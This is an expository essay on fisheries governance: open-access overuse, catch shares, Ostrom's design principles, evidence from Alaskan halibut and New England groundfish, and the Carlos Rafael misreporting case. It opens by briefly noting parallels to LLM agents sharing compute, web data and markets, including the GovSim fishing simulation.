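# Fisheries governance and what it teaches about AI agents that share resources

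## Why shared stocks are overused, and the rules tried against it

Fisheries governance is the set of rules on who may catch fish, how much, where and with what gear, together with the means of monitoring and enforcing them. Social scientists call such a combination an institution. Its usual purpose is to prevent overfishing, which is a danger wherever many boats fish the same water. Fish are a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people from catching them and each fish caught is no longer available to anyone else. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) put forests, groundwater and irrigation systems in the same class.

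A version of the problem now arises among AI agents. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a series of actions toward a goal, usually for a person or firm, called its principal. Agents with different principals may draw on the same computing power ("compute"), fetch data from the same websites, or sell in the same markets. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues note in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) that one agent's choices can then change the conditions that later agents face. Whether institutions from fisheries could help depends first on why fishers overfish.

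### Growth and the largest sustainable catch

A stock is the amount of a renewable resource present at a given time, such as the fish in a lake. A very small stock adds little each year because few fish are breeding. A stock that fills the lake adds nothing, because food and space have run out. The standard formula for what happens in between is logistic growth:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K)

Here S is the stock, K is the carrying capacity (the largest stock the water can support), and r is the growth rate of a small population. Growth is zero when S is 0 or K, and it peaks at rK/4 when S is K/2. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace indefinitely.

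In *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations* (1954), the biologist Milner Schaefer added fishing to the formula and applied the result to Pacific halibut. In his model the catch is qES, where E is fishing effort (say, the number of boats) and q is the fraction of the stock that one boat takes in a year. If the fleet stays the same size, the stock settles where regrowth equals catch, at S = K(1 − qE/r). Every added boat lowers that level. The total catch rises with the fleet until the stock falls to half of carrying capacity, and after that adding boats reduces the total catch.

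### Why open access uses up the surplus

*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, by the economist H. Scott Gordon (1954), explains how many boats will fish, which Schaefer's model does not. It considers open access, where anyone may take from the resource and no rule limits the total. New boats keep entering as long as a boat earns more than it costs to run. Entry stops only when revenue has fallen to equal cost, and by then the fishery's surplus, which economists call rent, is gone. Costs include what the crew and the money could have earned elsewhere, so fishers can still earn a living when rent is zero, but the valuable stock makes nobody better off than if they had done something else.

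*Bioeconomic Models*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives a numerical example. The sea supports 3.5 million tonnes of fish, the growth rate r is 0.36, each boat takes 0.04% of the stock a year, a tonne sells for $60, and a boat costs $30,000 a year. Those figures imply the following.

| Fleet | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 boats (largest surplus) | 2.38 million | 275,000 | $7.8 million |
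| 450 boats (largest catch) | 1.75 million | 315,000 | $5.4 million |
| 578 boats (open access) | 1.25 million | 289,000 | none |

Doubling the fleet from its most profitable size increases the catch by only 5%. A single owner of the whole fishery would not pay for the extra boats, but under open access nobody decides how large the fleet should be. Suppose 500 boats are already fishing and someone considers adding one more. The new boat would land about 620 tonnes, worth some $37,000, which comfortably covers its cost. But the fleet's total catch would eventually settle about 160 tonnes lower, because the smaller stock would grow less. The other boats would therefore lose about 780 tonnes between them.

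Catching less does not help the individual fisher. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, quotes two US government biologists who saw this among Alaskan canneries in 1919. They wrote that whatever one canner left in the water to spawn, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

Under open access, the stock settles at c/(pq), where c is the cost of a boat, p is the price of fish and q is how effectively a boat catches them. The stock therefore falls when boats get cheaper, fish prices rise or gear improves. In FAO's example, if a boat cost more than $42,000 a year, the stock would settle above half of carrying capacity, but the surplus would still vanish. Karpoff rightly emphasizes that a shared resource can lose its value to its users even if nobody exhausts it.

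The model holds prices, costs and technology constant and assumes the stock responds at once to changes in fishing effort. It also treats all fishers as alike; where they differ, Karpoff notes, the more efficient ones keep some of the surplus. In the model, fishing becomes unprofitable before the last fish is caught, but the stock survives only if enough fish remain to breed.

### A lake with five users

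*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation for LLM agents that shows the timing in a smaller example. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and five users fish it every month. Whatever they leave doubles by the start of the next month, up to the limit of 100. Starting from a full lake, they can take 50 tons in total, or 10 each, every month indefinitely. As in the logistic model, regrowth is greatest at half of capacity.

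Now let one user take 20 tons in the first month, while the other four take 10. After that everyone takes 10.

| Month | Stock at start (tons) | Catch | Left to breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

One user's excess catch in a single month empties the lake, even though all five users then go back to 10 tons each, because that catch is safe only when the lake is full. At 80 tons, cutting back to 6 tons each would have refilled the lake within a month. At 60 tons, the users would have had to cut back to 2 tons each. By the fourth month, refilling the lake would have taken two months without any fishing and a third at 6 tons each. A limit therefore has to change with the stock, which means someone has to measure the stock.

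If the five split the last 20 tons evenly, the greedy user ends up with 44 tons after four months, compared with 40 from steady restraint. Restraint pulls ahead in month five and yields 120 tons over a year, while the greedy user still has 44. So a selfish user who cares about next year has a reason to hold back, provided the others do too. Gordon's model cannot include this calculation, but later models do. In the theoretical work that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review, self-interested users can sustain a regenerating stock if future harvests matter enough to them, but sufficiently impatient users deplete it.

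### Four kinds of remedy

The oldest response is to limit fishing effort by restricting the number or length of boats, the days they may go out, or the mesh size of their nets. On the lake, this might mean that everyone fishes only five days a month. Such rules are fairly easy to check from the dock. Their weakness is that fishers can still increase their catch within the limits. A fisher allowed only five days has a strong incentive to buy a faster boat for those days, and regulators then have to tighten the limit to get the same effect.

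A government can instead limit the catch. The total allowable catch, or cap, limits everyone's combined harvest for a season or year. When the fleet reaches it, fishing stops until the next season. For the full lake, the monthly cap would be 50 tons. The cap protects the stock if the count is right and boats obey the closure, but no one owns any of the 50 tons until they catch it. This causes a race to fish, in which users rush to catch fish before others do. They spend the surplus on speed, much as they spent it on extra boats under open access.

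Dividing the cap among users removes their reason to hurry. A catch share is a secure right of a person or group to a fixed part of the cap, here a fifth, so each user has 10 tons when the cap is 50 and 6 tons when it is 30. Some catch shares can't be transferred, but an individual transferable quota (ITQ) is held by one person or firm and can be sold or leased. A user with a leaky boat might lease out the 10 tons to a neighbor who can catch them more cheaply, and both would gain. The system depends on knowing who landed what, because a fisher who can hide 5 tons has little reason to buy quota for them.

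Under co-management, users and a government share the work of making and enforcing the rules. The five on the lake might set the month's catch at a meeting and watch one another's landings, while the state keeps strangers out and backs up the penalties. The five could choose effort limits, a cap or shares, so co-management can be combined with any of the other remedies.

Advocates of ITQs and of co-management disagree about which rights matter. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom separates five: to enter a resource, harvest from it, manage it, exclude others, and sell or lease any of these rights. Her colleague Edella Schlager compared inshore fisheries and found that fishers who could enter, harvest and manage were able to organize themselves, and that those who could also exclude outsiders did so more effectively. The right to sell was less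 essential than many economists had claimed when they assumed that people without it had no property at all.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's objection

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined herdsmen grazing cattle on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds of its sale but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Users of the lake face the same incentive. A user who takes 10 extra tons keeps all 10, while next month's stock is 20 tons smaller and that user's one-fifth share of the loss is only 4 tons. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail. He wanted private property where a resource can be fenced, and elsewhere "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", in the form of laws and taxes.

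Ostrom objected that Hardin had described open access and called it a commons. Real common pastures and fishing grounds often had members, rules and ways of excluding outsiders. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop had complained in 1975 that economists were mistaking such institutions for open access. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, add that Hardin confused the resource, such as a pasture, with the rule that it is open to all. Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, partly conceded the point, judging that the most serious mistake in his essay was leaving out the word "unmanaged".

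He also assumed that the herdsmen do not talk to each other. Ostrom and two colleagues tested the effect of talking in the laboratory. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less per token as more went in. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but game theory predicted that they would put in 64. When they could not communicate, they put in even more. When they could discuss the problem face to face, they cut back and earned more, although nothing bound them to their promises.

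Outside the laboratory, Schlager's 44 groups of inshore fishers included 33 with informal rules on who could fish and how. That proportion says little about fisheries in general, because it comes from places that scholars had chosen to write about. It does show that self-organization is possible. Ostrom then tried to find the specific rules that lasting institutions shared, and could not. There were 27 kinds of rule about membership alone. What the long-lived cases had in common was more general, and she put it into eight design principles:

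1. Boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Fit and fairness: the rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Participation: most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: the users, or people answerable to them, watch both the harvest and the resource.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first offense costs little, and repeated offenses cost more.
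6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Recognition: the government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested layers: where a resource is part of a larger system, small bodies work within larger ones.

The small first penalty puzzled Ostrom, since theories of crime held that fines should be large enough to deter. She came to see it as a way to tell the offender that others are watching and everyone else that cheats get caught. This second message matters to people who will follow a rule only while most others do.

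Ostrom's student Michael Cox coded 33 studies that had tested the principles. Twenty-four supported them, five counted against them, and four were neutral. Only two of the 33 dealt specifically with inshore fisheries. The principles also describe institutions that had already survived. Ostrom treated why some groups organize in the first place as a separate question, with a different list of causes.

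### Depletion and congestion

Overfishing causes depletion, meaning that the stock itself shrinks. Overuse this month leaves fewer fish next month, even if everyone has stopped overfishing by then. Many other shared resources suffer mainly from congestion, in which service slows under heavy use and recovers once demand falls. For example, if a server that can answer 100 requests a minute receives 120 a minute for ten minutes, a backlog of 200 requests builds up. If demand then drops to 80 a minute, the backlog clears in ten minutes and the server works as well as before.

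Drivers and fishers face the same incentive. A driver who joins a crowded road weighs the trip against their own delay and ignores the delay to everyone behind, just as the owner of the 501st boat ignores the other 500. Congestion can therefore waste as much value as overfishing while it lasts. But a mistake in the rules does less harm on a road, because the damage ends with the rush and there is no breeding stock to protect. The distinction between congestion and depletion is not perfectly sharp, since heavy traffic also wears out a road, as Frischmann and colleagues point out.

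The problem with sharing compute is mostly congestion. A busy data center makes its users wait, but its capacity is still there the next morning. Web data is a mixed case. Agents cannot deplete the web by reading it, because copying a page leaves the page intact, but their requests can clog the server that holds it. Over time, they may also reduce the supply of new pages. Frischmann and colleagues describe how people who cannot recover the cost of producing ideas may produce fewer of them, and a publisher whose readers all send agents may do the same. In markets, sellers compete for the same customers, and the counterpart of heavy fishing is cutting prices. Buyers gain from those cuts, so an agreement to hold back, which would save a lake's fish, can be an illegal cartel when sellers make it.

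## Catch shares: Alaskan halibut and the worldwide comparisons

Pacific halibut is a large flatfish that boats off Alaska catch with long lines of baited hooks. Until 1995 the fishery had a cap but no individual shares, and the race to fish was extreme. Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* reports that boats caught the quota in two or three openings of 24 hours each. A crew that stayed in port during a storm could lose much of its halibut income for the year. Alaska's licensing agency, the Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission (CFEC), describes crowded grounds where boats tangled and lost gear, and where fish went to waste. Because all the halibut reached the docks at once, processors had to freeze it and sell it over many months, which lowered the price fishers received.

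Most of the boats and gear used to catch Alaskan halibut were also used in other fisheries, as FAO points out in a case study, so the short openings did not prove that Alaska had far too many boats. But the short openings did make the halibut less valuable and more dangerous to catch.

### Alaskan halibut after 1995

In 1995 the US government divided the cap into individual fishing quotas (IFQs), an American term for catch shares that belong to individuals. Holders could then catch their percentage of the cap at any time between March and November. The season is still that long, running from March 26 to December 7 in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Alaska Sablefish Season Syncs with Halibut to Save Fish* (2026), which covers sablefish, a species that boats catch on the same dates.

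Knapp reports that early in the program, the proportion of halibut sold fresh more than doubled, and prices rose both at the dock and at wholesale. Deaths in the fishery and Coast Guard rescues fell sharply. The fishery also employed fewer people at a time as average crews shrank, and the number of quota holders fell from about 5,500 to 4,420 after owners had transferred about 14% of the quota.

British Columbia is a useful comparison because it introduced individual halibut quotas in 1991, four years before Alaska did. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, reviews research on the years in between. The share of halibut that Canadian wholesalers sold fresh rose from 42% to 94%, while Alaskan halibut still went into freezers. The price premium for Canadian halibut over Alaskan halibut grew from 15% to 70%. Part of that premium may have depended on Alaska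 adopting quotas later, since Canadian boats had little competition in the fresh market.

Anyone who wants to start fishing for halibut now has to buy quota from an existing holder. In 2017, quota in southern Alaska cost about $60 a pound (Mongabay, *Protecting fish and fishers*, 2017), so the right to land 10,000 pounds a year cost around $600,000. To slow the concentration of ownership, Alaska bars most companies from buying halibut quota and limits how much one person can own.

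Because a cap limited the total catch both before and after 1995, the changes in timing, safety and price show what shares can add to a cap, but give little evidence about whether shares protect fish.

### Thirty-nine American fisheries

Halibut, which economists had cited for years, was a dramatic case and might not be typical. In *Slowing the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith matched each of 39 US fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, then compared how the two changed. If a fishery with shares spread its catch over two more months than before, and its control over one more, they would attribute one month to the shares. This removes the effect of anything that affects both fisheries equally, such as a rise in fuel prices.

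A control fishery is only useful if the new policy doesn't affect it. If catch shares had pushed boats out of one fishery and into its control, the extra boats would have sped up the race to fish there and exaggerated the difference between the two. Distance and limits on licenses made that unlikely, as the later paper on prices explains.

KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017) reported that fishers took about an extra month, on average, to land their catch under shares. EDF's *Sharing the catch means more for everyone* gives a much larger change, with average seasons going from 63 to 245 days. EDF is an environmental group that promotes catch shares, and its figure is a simple before-and-after comparison. It also measures how long a season is open, and a fishery can be open for 245 days while most of its fish come ashore in a few busy weeks. The one-month figure is a matched estimate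 and the better guide to how far shares slow fishing down.

But one month is an average of very different cases. In some fisheries, earlier regulations had already stretched out the season, so shares had little room to lengthen it further. In a few, the season got shorter. In New England, the cod season lengthened relative to its control while the haddock season shortened, according to Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018). The sample also omits some of Alaska's largest programs, including those for pollock and crab, because monthly data weren't available for them.

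The haddock result makes sense given what a fisher with a guaranteed share gains by going slowly. *Seasonal Harvest Patterns in Multispecies Fisheries*, by Birkenbach, Cojocaru and colleagues, models a quota owner who chooses when to fish. If the price doesn't depend on how much the fleet lands, the owner does best to catch everything in the first month, when fish are easiest to find and the money arrives soonest. Waiting pays if large landings lower the price. Suppose a fleet has 100 tonnes to sell, and the price per kilogram is $10 minus 5 cents for every tonne landed that month. Selling everything in one month brings $5 a kilogram, or $500,000, while selling 10 tonnes a month for ten months brings $9.50 a kilogram, or $950,000.

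When the model includes a second species, the boat can't fish for both at once. In Norway, large landings of cod lower its price, but haddock sells in a world market for white fish, where Norwegian landings hardly affect the price. The boat's owner in the model therefore spreads the cod catch over the year and may catch the haddock early to leave time for the cod. Records of Norwegian trawlers fit this pattern. Ending the race thus lets fishers choose when to catch each species, and their choice depends on the market.

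Prices vary for similar reasons. Birkenbach and colleagues found mixed results for prices in the same 39 fisheries. Species whose prices rose tended to have a good market for fresh fish, as halibut does. For some of the species whose prices fell, fishers probably had more to gain by cutting costs.

*Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* (Liese, Crosson and Claydon, 2023) compares two neighboring fisheries, and both costs and prices matter in the comparison. Boats in the Gulf of Mexico and off the southeastern US coast catch the same mix of snapper, grouper and tilefish with the same kind of gear and sell it in the same markets. The Gulf has ITQs for all its major species, while the Atlantic side relies on trip limits and closed seasons. Gulf boats can land golden tilefish all year, but on the Atlantic side in 2020, regulators closed the longline season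 for the species on February 18, found that boats had not yet reached the limit, and reopened it for nine days in March.

The Gulf fishery's surplus was larger by about 30% of revenue. Atlantic boats had lost nearly all of their potential surplus to lower prices and wasted fuel. Gordon predicted this loss for open access, but the Atlantic fishery limits both its boats and its catch. The two fisheries may also differ in ways unrelated to quotas, though few pairs are this similar.

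### What a 2% share changes

A share takes away its holder's reason to hurry, but it does much less to stop the holder from catching too much. Suppose a firm with 2% of the quota secretly lands an extra tonne and, because those fish can no longer breed, the fleet has to catch two tonnes less over the following years. The firm gains one tonne now and later loses 2% of two tonnes, which is 0.04 tonnes. The other holders lose the remaining 1.96 tonnes.

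More generally, let s be the firm's share and L the number of tonnes of future catch that the fishery loses for each extra tonne taken now, with later years counting for less. The firm loses sL tonnes of future catch for every tonne it gains by cheating, so restraint is in its own interest only if sL is greater than 1. A sole owner would hold back if L were just above 1, but for the firm with 2%, L would have to be above 50.

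Enforcement has to make up the difference. If a tonne brings a profit of v, inspectors detect an illegal tonne with probability d, and the fine per tonne is f, then cheating loses money on average when

df > v(1 − sL)

With a profit of $5,000 a tonne, a 2% share and L equal to 2, the expected fine must be more than $4,800 a tonne. If inspectors detect one illegal tonne in ten, the fine itself must be more than $48,000 a tonne. Where boats can easily misreport their catches, d is close to zero and no realistic fine is large enough.

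Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues, in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (2012), describe how quota systems commonly handle catches above or below quota. Boats face a penalty if they land more than their quota, but many programs let them carry unused quota into the next year. A boat that catches too much by accident can often lease quota from one that caught too little. Without shares, an excess lowers the whole fleet's cap the next year, while the boat that caused it keeps the fish.

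The incentives are much better for choosing the cap. If regulators cut everyone's catch this year to let the stock grow, someone with 2% of the quota bears 2% of the reduction and later receives 2% of the gain. Both are the same fraction of what a sole owner would lose and gain, so the holder should want the same cap as a sole owner would. Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, note that a healthy stock also raises the price of quota, which gives owners a reason to lobby for sustainable limits and report cheats. They add that markets can weaken people's sense of stewardship, especially if the people on the boats lease their quota from absentee owners. An owner who badly needs money this year may also still want a high cap.

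In theory, then, catch shares have a clear advantage in the timing of fishing, but they help protect stocks only indirectly, through enforcement and the politics of setting the cap.

### Collapse in 11,135 fisheries

In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) made the best-known attempt to measure how catch shares affect fish stocks. They compiled catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted individual transferable quotas (ITQs) by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its highest recorded catch up to that year. By this definition, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003. The rate among ITQ fisheries was about half that of the others.

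Governments had introduced ITQs mainly in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, and fisheries there might have done better anyway. So Costello and colleagues compared ITQ fisheries with others that seemed equally likely to adopt ITQs, given their ecosystem or the kind of fish, and the ITQ fisheries still did better. Without ITQs, the risk of collapse rose by about 0.54 percentage points a year. Each year under an ITQ lowered it by 0.37 to 0.54 points, which roughly canceled the trend. They estimated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003.

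The definition of collapse is a weak point, because catches can also fall when a regulator cuts the cap to rebuild a stock or when buyers lose interest. A fishery that closes for a few years so that its fish can recover would count as collapsed the whole time. Costello and colleagues knew that stock sizes would be a better measure, but no worldwide database of them existed. They tried stricter thresholds, from 1% to 6% of the highest catch, and still found an advantage for ITQs. Stricter thresholds reduce the risk of mistaking ordinary fluctuations for collapse, but they don't help if the catch is low for reasons unrelated to the stock.

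A fishery's condition may also affect whether it adopts catch shares. Isaksen and Richter point out that a profitable fishery has wealth to divide, so its users may agree to shares more readily. In that case, a stock that was already healthy would make shares look more effective than they are. But a crisis can also persuade fishers to accept new rules, which would make shares look less effective than they are. Matching fisheries by species and region does not show which happened.

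Finally, an ITQ is a share of a cap, so a fishery that adopts ITQs may be getting a strict cap for the first time. When the Gulf of Mexico introduced ITQs for red snapper in 2007, regulators also made a large cut to the cap, as Liese and colleagues mention. The regulators reversed the cut as the stock recovered. A study that recorded only whether the fishery had ITQs would attribute the effects of both changes to the ITQs. Costello and colleagues did not separate the two, and they warned that their results were not a blanket endorsement of catch shares.

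### Separating the shares from the cap

Melnychuk and colleagues compared catch shares with caps alone, using scientific estimates of stocks and fishing rates instead of relying only on catch data. Their data covered 345 stocks in 11 regions between 2000 and 2004. They classed a stock as seriously over-exploited if boats caught fish at more than 1.5 times the target rate.

| How regulators limited fishing | Stocks with fishing-rate data | Seriously over-exploited |
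|---|---|---|
| Catch shares for more than 75% of the catch | 55 | 9% |
| Catch shares for 25–75% of the catch | 24 | 17% |
| A cap, with few or no shares | 67 | 13% |
| Effort limits | 27 | 41% |

Most of the improvement in the table comes from having a cap. Adding shares makes a small difference, with about 5 of 55 stocks under shares against 9 of 67 under caps alone. When the researchers compared stocks that were similarly likely to be under shares, they still found less serious over-exploitation in those that had them, so the difference may be real.

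The 41% needs some caution too. Of the 27 stocks under effort limits, 21 were off the northeastern United States, so the figure could partly reflect how that region managed its fisheries. Region mattered more than any other factor in the study. Off Alaska and the US West Coast, most stocks had caps without shares in those years, yet boats usually fished below the target rate and stocks were above their target size. Those regions had evidently set caps cautious enough to work without shares.

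The clearest effect of catch shares was that catches varied less around the cap when individuals were responsible for their own part of it. Shares had no detectable effect on biomass, the total weight of living fish in a stock.

There are several possible reasons for that. Five years is a short period, and weather and food supply also affect fish stocks. Shares may also push different stocks in opposite directions. If a stock is larger than its most profitable size, quota owners gain by fishing it harder, while owners of a depleted stock gain by letting it grow. The average effect across both kinds could be close to zero. A study by Costello and Corbett Grainger, cited by Isaksen and Richter, supports this explanation. It found that ITQs helped over-exploited stocks and made no difference to healthy ones.

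The same group later analyzed 167 stocks under catch shares and found that 63% were above their target biomass or within 10% of it, according to Conservation Evidence's *Introduce catch shares*. Without a similar figure for fisheries that lacked shares, this seemingly more favorable result shows only that many stocks under catch shares were in good condition.

### Later tests of cause and effect

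Thebaud, Innes and Ellis (2012), in *From anecdotes to scientific evidence?*, reviewed a decade of research on transferable catch shares and found that systematic assessments were still rare. Isaksen and Richter's study is one of the few since then to address reverse causality directly. Their main sample had more than 7,000 fisheries, each defined as one species in one country's waters. About 4% had some form of quota or other exclusive right. They again inferred that a fishery had collapsed when its catch was below 10% of its maximum.

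They found that the fisheries that later adopted shares were already diverging from the others before they did so, which confirms that the simplest comparisons are misleading. After they controlled for national income, population growth, the condition of other stocks in the same waters and several other factors, the trends before adoption became more alike, and the estimated effect of shares fell from 10 to 7 percentage points.

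The difference also took a long time to appear. For the first 10 to 15 years, fisheries with shares did only slightly better. They were about 7 points less likely to have collapsed after 15 years, 11 points after 20, and 21 points after 26. Slow recovery of the fish would explain the delay and help explain why a five-year snapshot showed no change in biomass.

Isaksen and Richter then looked for something that makes a country more likely to adopt fishing quotas but has no direct effect on its fish. They chose tradable permits for resources such as water and forests in the five nearest countries, with a delay of five years. They reasoned that enthusiasm for this kind of policy spreads between neighbors. If fewer collapses follow the quotas adopted because of that enthusiasm, the health of the stocks can't have caused those quotas.

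The results varied widely between versions of the test. Two versions gave reductions of 13 and 15 percentage points, but with the fullest set of controls the estimate changed sign and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another version implied that shares prevent new collapses in 8 to 10% of fisheries every year, which is hard to take literally because only about 3% collapse in an average year. The 7-point estimate from the simpler comparison is more believable, although it could partly reflect better government in the countries that chose shares.

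The evidence on biomass remains incomplete. Isaksen and Richter saw a similar pattern in the few stocks with direct measurements, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. A much larger set of simulated biomass figures supported the pattern, but those figures were derived from the catch data, so they are not an independent check.

The benefits also varied. Shares worked better where holders could sell them and where the law strongly protected property. They also worked better for valuable species and fast-growing ones. Isaksen and Richter found that many fisheries have either suitable fish or strong institutions, but rarely both.

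The newest evidence concerns rebuilding limits rather than catch shares. In 1996 the US Congress set scientific thresholds for rebuilding overfished stocks. The European Union had comparable fisheries but adopted similar laws only recently, so Frank and Oremus (2025) used European stocks to estimate what would have happened without the American policy. Depleted stocks under the US policy grew 52% larger than the comparison stocks, and catches and revenue recovered at least to their earlier levels. Some American fisheries adopted catch shares during the same period, but the law mainly requires regulators to let depleted stocks recover, whether or not anyone owns a share.

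### Northern cod and snow crab

Northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, declined despite individual quotas because the cap on the total catch was too high. Canada gave its offshore trawler companies individual quotas from 1982, so they did not have to race one another for the offshore catch. But scientists had overestimated the stock. They relied partly on the trawlers' catch per hour, which in Schaefer's model is proportional to the number of fish. Cod, however, gather in dense shoals even when few are left, and crews with modern equipment kept finding them, so catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank.

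By 1989 scientists had recognized the mistake. They advised that a cap of about 125,000 tonnes would meet the government's own target for fishing pressure. The government feared job losses and set the cap at 235,000 tonnes. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Biologists still disagree about how far unusually cold water contributed to the collapse, but for years boats had caught far more than the target allowed, and much of that catch was legal. The moratorium lasted until 2024.

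Snow crab in the Bering Sea had better protection. Alaska's crab fisheries received transferable quotas in 2005, and Hakai Magazine's *Choosing Winners and Losers in Alaska’s Crab Fishery* describes how this left fewer but longer-lasting jobs. Regulators also normally surveyed the crabs every summer, and in 2018 they found record numbers. The Bering Sea was exceptionally warm that year and the next, and by 2021 about ten billion crabs had disappeared.

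Federal biologists concluded that most of the missing crabs had probably starved. Crabs need more food in warmer water, and more of them than usual were competing for it. Fishing could not explain the loss, since crews keep only large males and the missing crabs included huge numbers of young ones and females. Regulators cut the cap from 45 million pounds to 5.6 million for the 2021–22 season, then closed the fishery for two seasons, during which quota holders kept their percentages but could catch nothing.

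Across these fisheries, success depended on an enforced catch limit that matched the actual size of the stock, and on ocean conditions the fish could survive.

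## New England groundfish: quotas without reliable counting

A regulator can enforce a cap only if it knows what boats catch. For years, New England had unreliable catch records for groundfish, which live near the seabed and include cod, haddock and flounder. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is the federal agency in charge of the fishery.

New England's groundfish fishery began a new system of catch shares in 2010. Cronin and Labaree (2020) explain in *Community Perspective* that boats could join groups called sectors and escape the old limits on days at sea. Each boat brings its sector a percentage of the cap for each stock, based on the boat's past catch. NOAA Fisheries' *Fishing Year 2026 Sectors* lists 15 sectors, which can trade quota with one another. A sector that exceeds its quota must cover the excess with quota from another sector or lose that amount the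 next year. The system has elements of co-management, since each sector writes its own penalties and hires a manager, who reports the catch to NOAA every week.

NOAA can compare two records of each landing, one from the captain and one from the dealer who buys the fish. But the dealer never sees the fish the crew threw overboard, so there is no second record to check the captain's report of them against. NOAA therefore relies on observers on some trips and applies the discard rate they record to the trips without observers. The environmental groups CLF and EDF complained in a letter to NOAA that the target share of trips with observers had fallen to 14% by 2016. In 2018 the target was 15%, but according to EDF's *NOAA Report*, observers were on only 6 or 7% of trips.

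### How Carlos Rafael hid his catch

Carlos Rafael owned one of the largest fishing businesses in the United States, based in New Bedford, Massachusetts. He also owned Carlos Seafood, a dealer that bought fish from his boats. Between 2012 and January 2016 he misreported about 782,812 pounds (355 tonnes) of fish, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Owner of One of the Nation's Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses Sentenced*. He recorded cod, sole and other fish with tight quotas as haddock or another species with a generous quota.

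*Affidavit of Special Agent Ronald Mullet in Support of Criminal Complaint*, written by a tax investigator, traces a single landing. On January 25, 2016, one of Rafael's boats brought in 4,595 pounds of American plaice, a flatfish that fishers call dabs, and Carlos Seafood reported it as haddock. The captain's report also listed haddock sold to Carlos Seafood, so comparing the two records would not have exposed the switch. The price might have exposed it, because most of this "haddock" cost $2.75 a pound on a day when real haddock sold for $1.52 at the local auction.

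Rafael expected to have 15 million pounds of haddock quota that year, far more than he could catch, so he could hide large amounts of other fish by reporting them as haddock. Extra quota for dabs would have cost him about $1 a pound.

He was caught when he tried to sell the business. After a newspaper reported in January 2015 that he was looking for a buyer, undercover agents approached him posing as criminals with money to invest. He asked for $175 million, though his books showed an income of only $3–4 million a year. To justify the price, he showed them a ledger of secret cash sales to a wholesaler in New York. At a later meeting, he and his bookkeeper explained how they falsified the reports.

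*Codfather Case Studied by Law Enforcement* (Fishermen's Voice, 2020) describes how investigators then measured the fraud. They took the weight of fish the company had sold and subtracted the landings it had reported and any fish it had bought from others. For example, if it sold 10,000 pounds of grey sole, reported 3,000 and bought 500, it had hidden 6,500 pounds.

Rafael was probably not the only one cheating. The Coast Guard identified more than 350 suspicious trips by boats from several sectors between 2011 and 2015, and estimated that the boats might have misreported up to 2.5 million pounds. Some captains appeared to have reported their fish as caught in a neighboring area where their sector had quota left. An inspector at the dock can identify and weigh a cod but can't tell where it was caught.

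### The permits and the sector

Rafael pleaded guilty in March 2017. He received 46 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, and had to pay $108,929 in restitution to the Treasury. Prosecutors also wanted him to forfeit 13 boats and their permits, worth about $30 million. In *United States v. Rafael*, the judge, Young (2017), ruled that forfeiting all of this would violate the US Constitution because it would be grossly disproportionate to the offense. He ordered Rafael to give up four boats and their permits. The U.S. Attorney's Office valued these at about $2.26 million in its *United States' Motion for Reconsideration of Forfeitability of Vessels and Permits* (2017).

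Under a 2019 civil settlement, Rafael paid another $3.01 million and agreed to leave commercial fishing and sell his remaining boats and permits. NOAA Fisheries' *Details of the Settlement of the Government's Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael* notes that he could keep the proceeds. It also mentions two forfeited boats, not four. Seventeen of his captains were suspended for 20 to 200 days. Rafael told The New Bedford Light that he had netted about $102 million from selling the fleet, much of it from scallop boats, which he had not used in the fraud. Blue Harvest, a company backed by private equity, bought his last 12 boats and 27 groundfish permits for $19.8 million, then went bankrupt.

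All of Rafael's groundfish permits belonged to Northeast Fishery Sector IX. In principle, a shared quota gives members a reason to watch one another, because one boat's excess catch hurts them all. But Rafael was the sector's president, and his daughter was its manager. Unlike the monitors in Ostrom's long-lasting institutions, who answered to the users as a group, the sector's monitor answered to its most powerful member.

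After the guilty plea, the sector replaced most of its board, but it did not account to NOAA for the hidden catch or show that it had disciplined anyone. NOAA closed the sector in November (Federal Register, *Disapproval of Northeast Fishery Sector IX Operational Plan*, 2017). Its boats, including those whose owners had no part in the fraud, had to stop fishing for groundfish.

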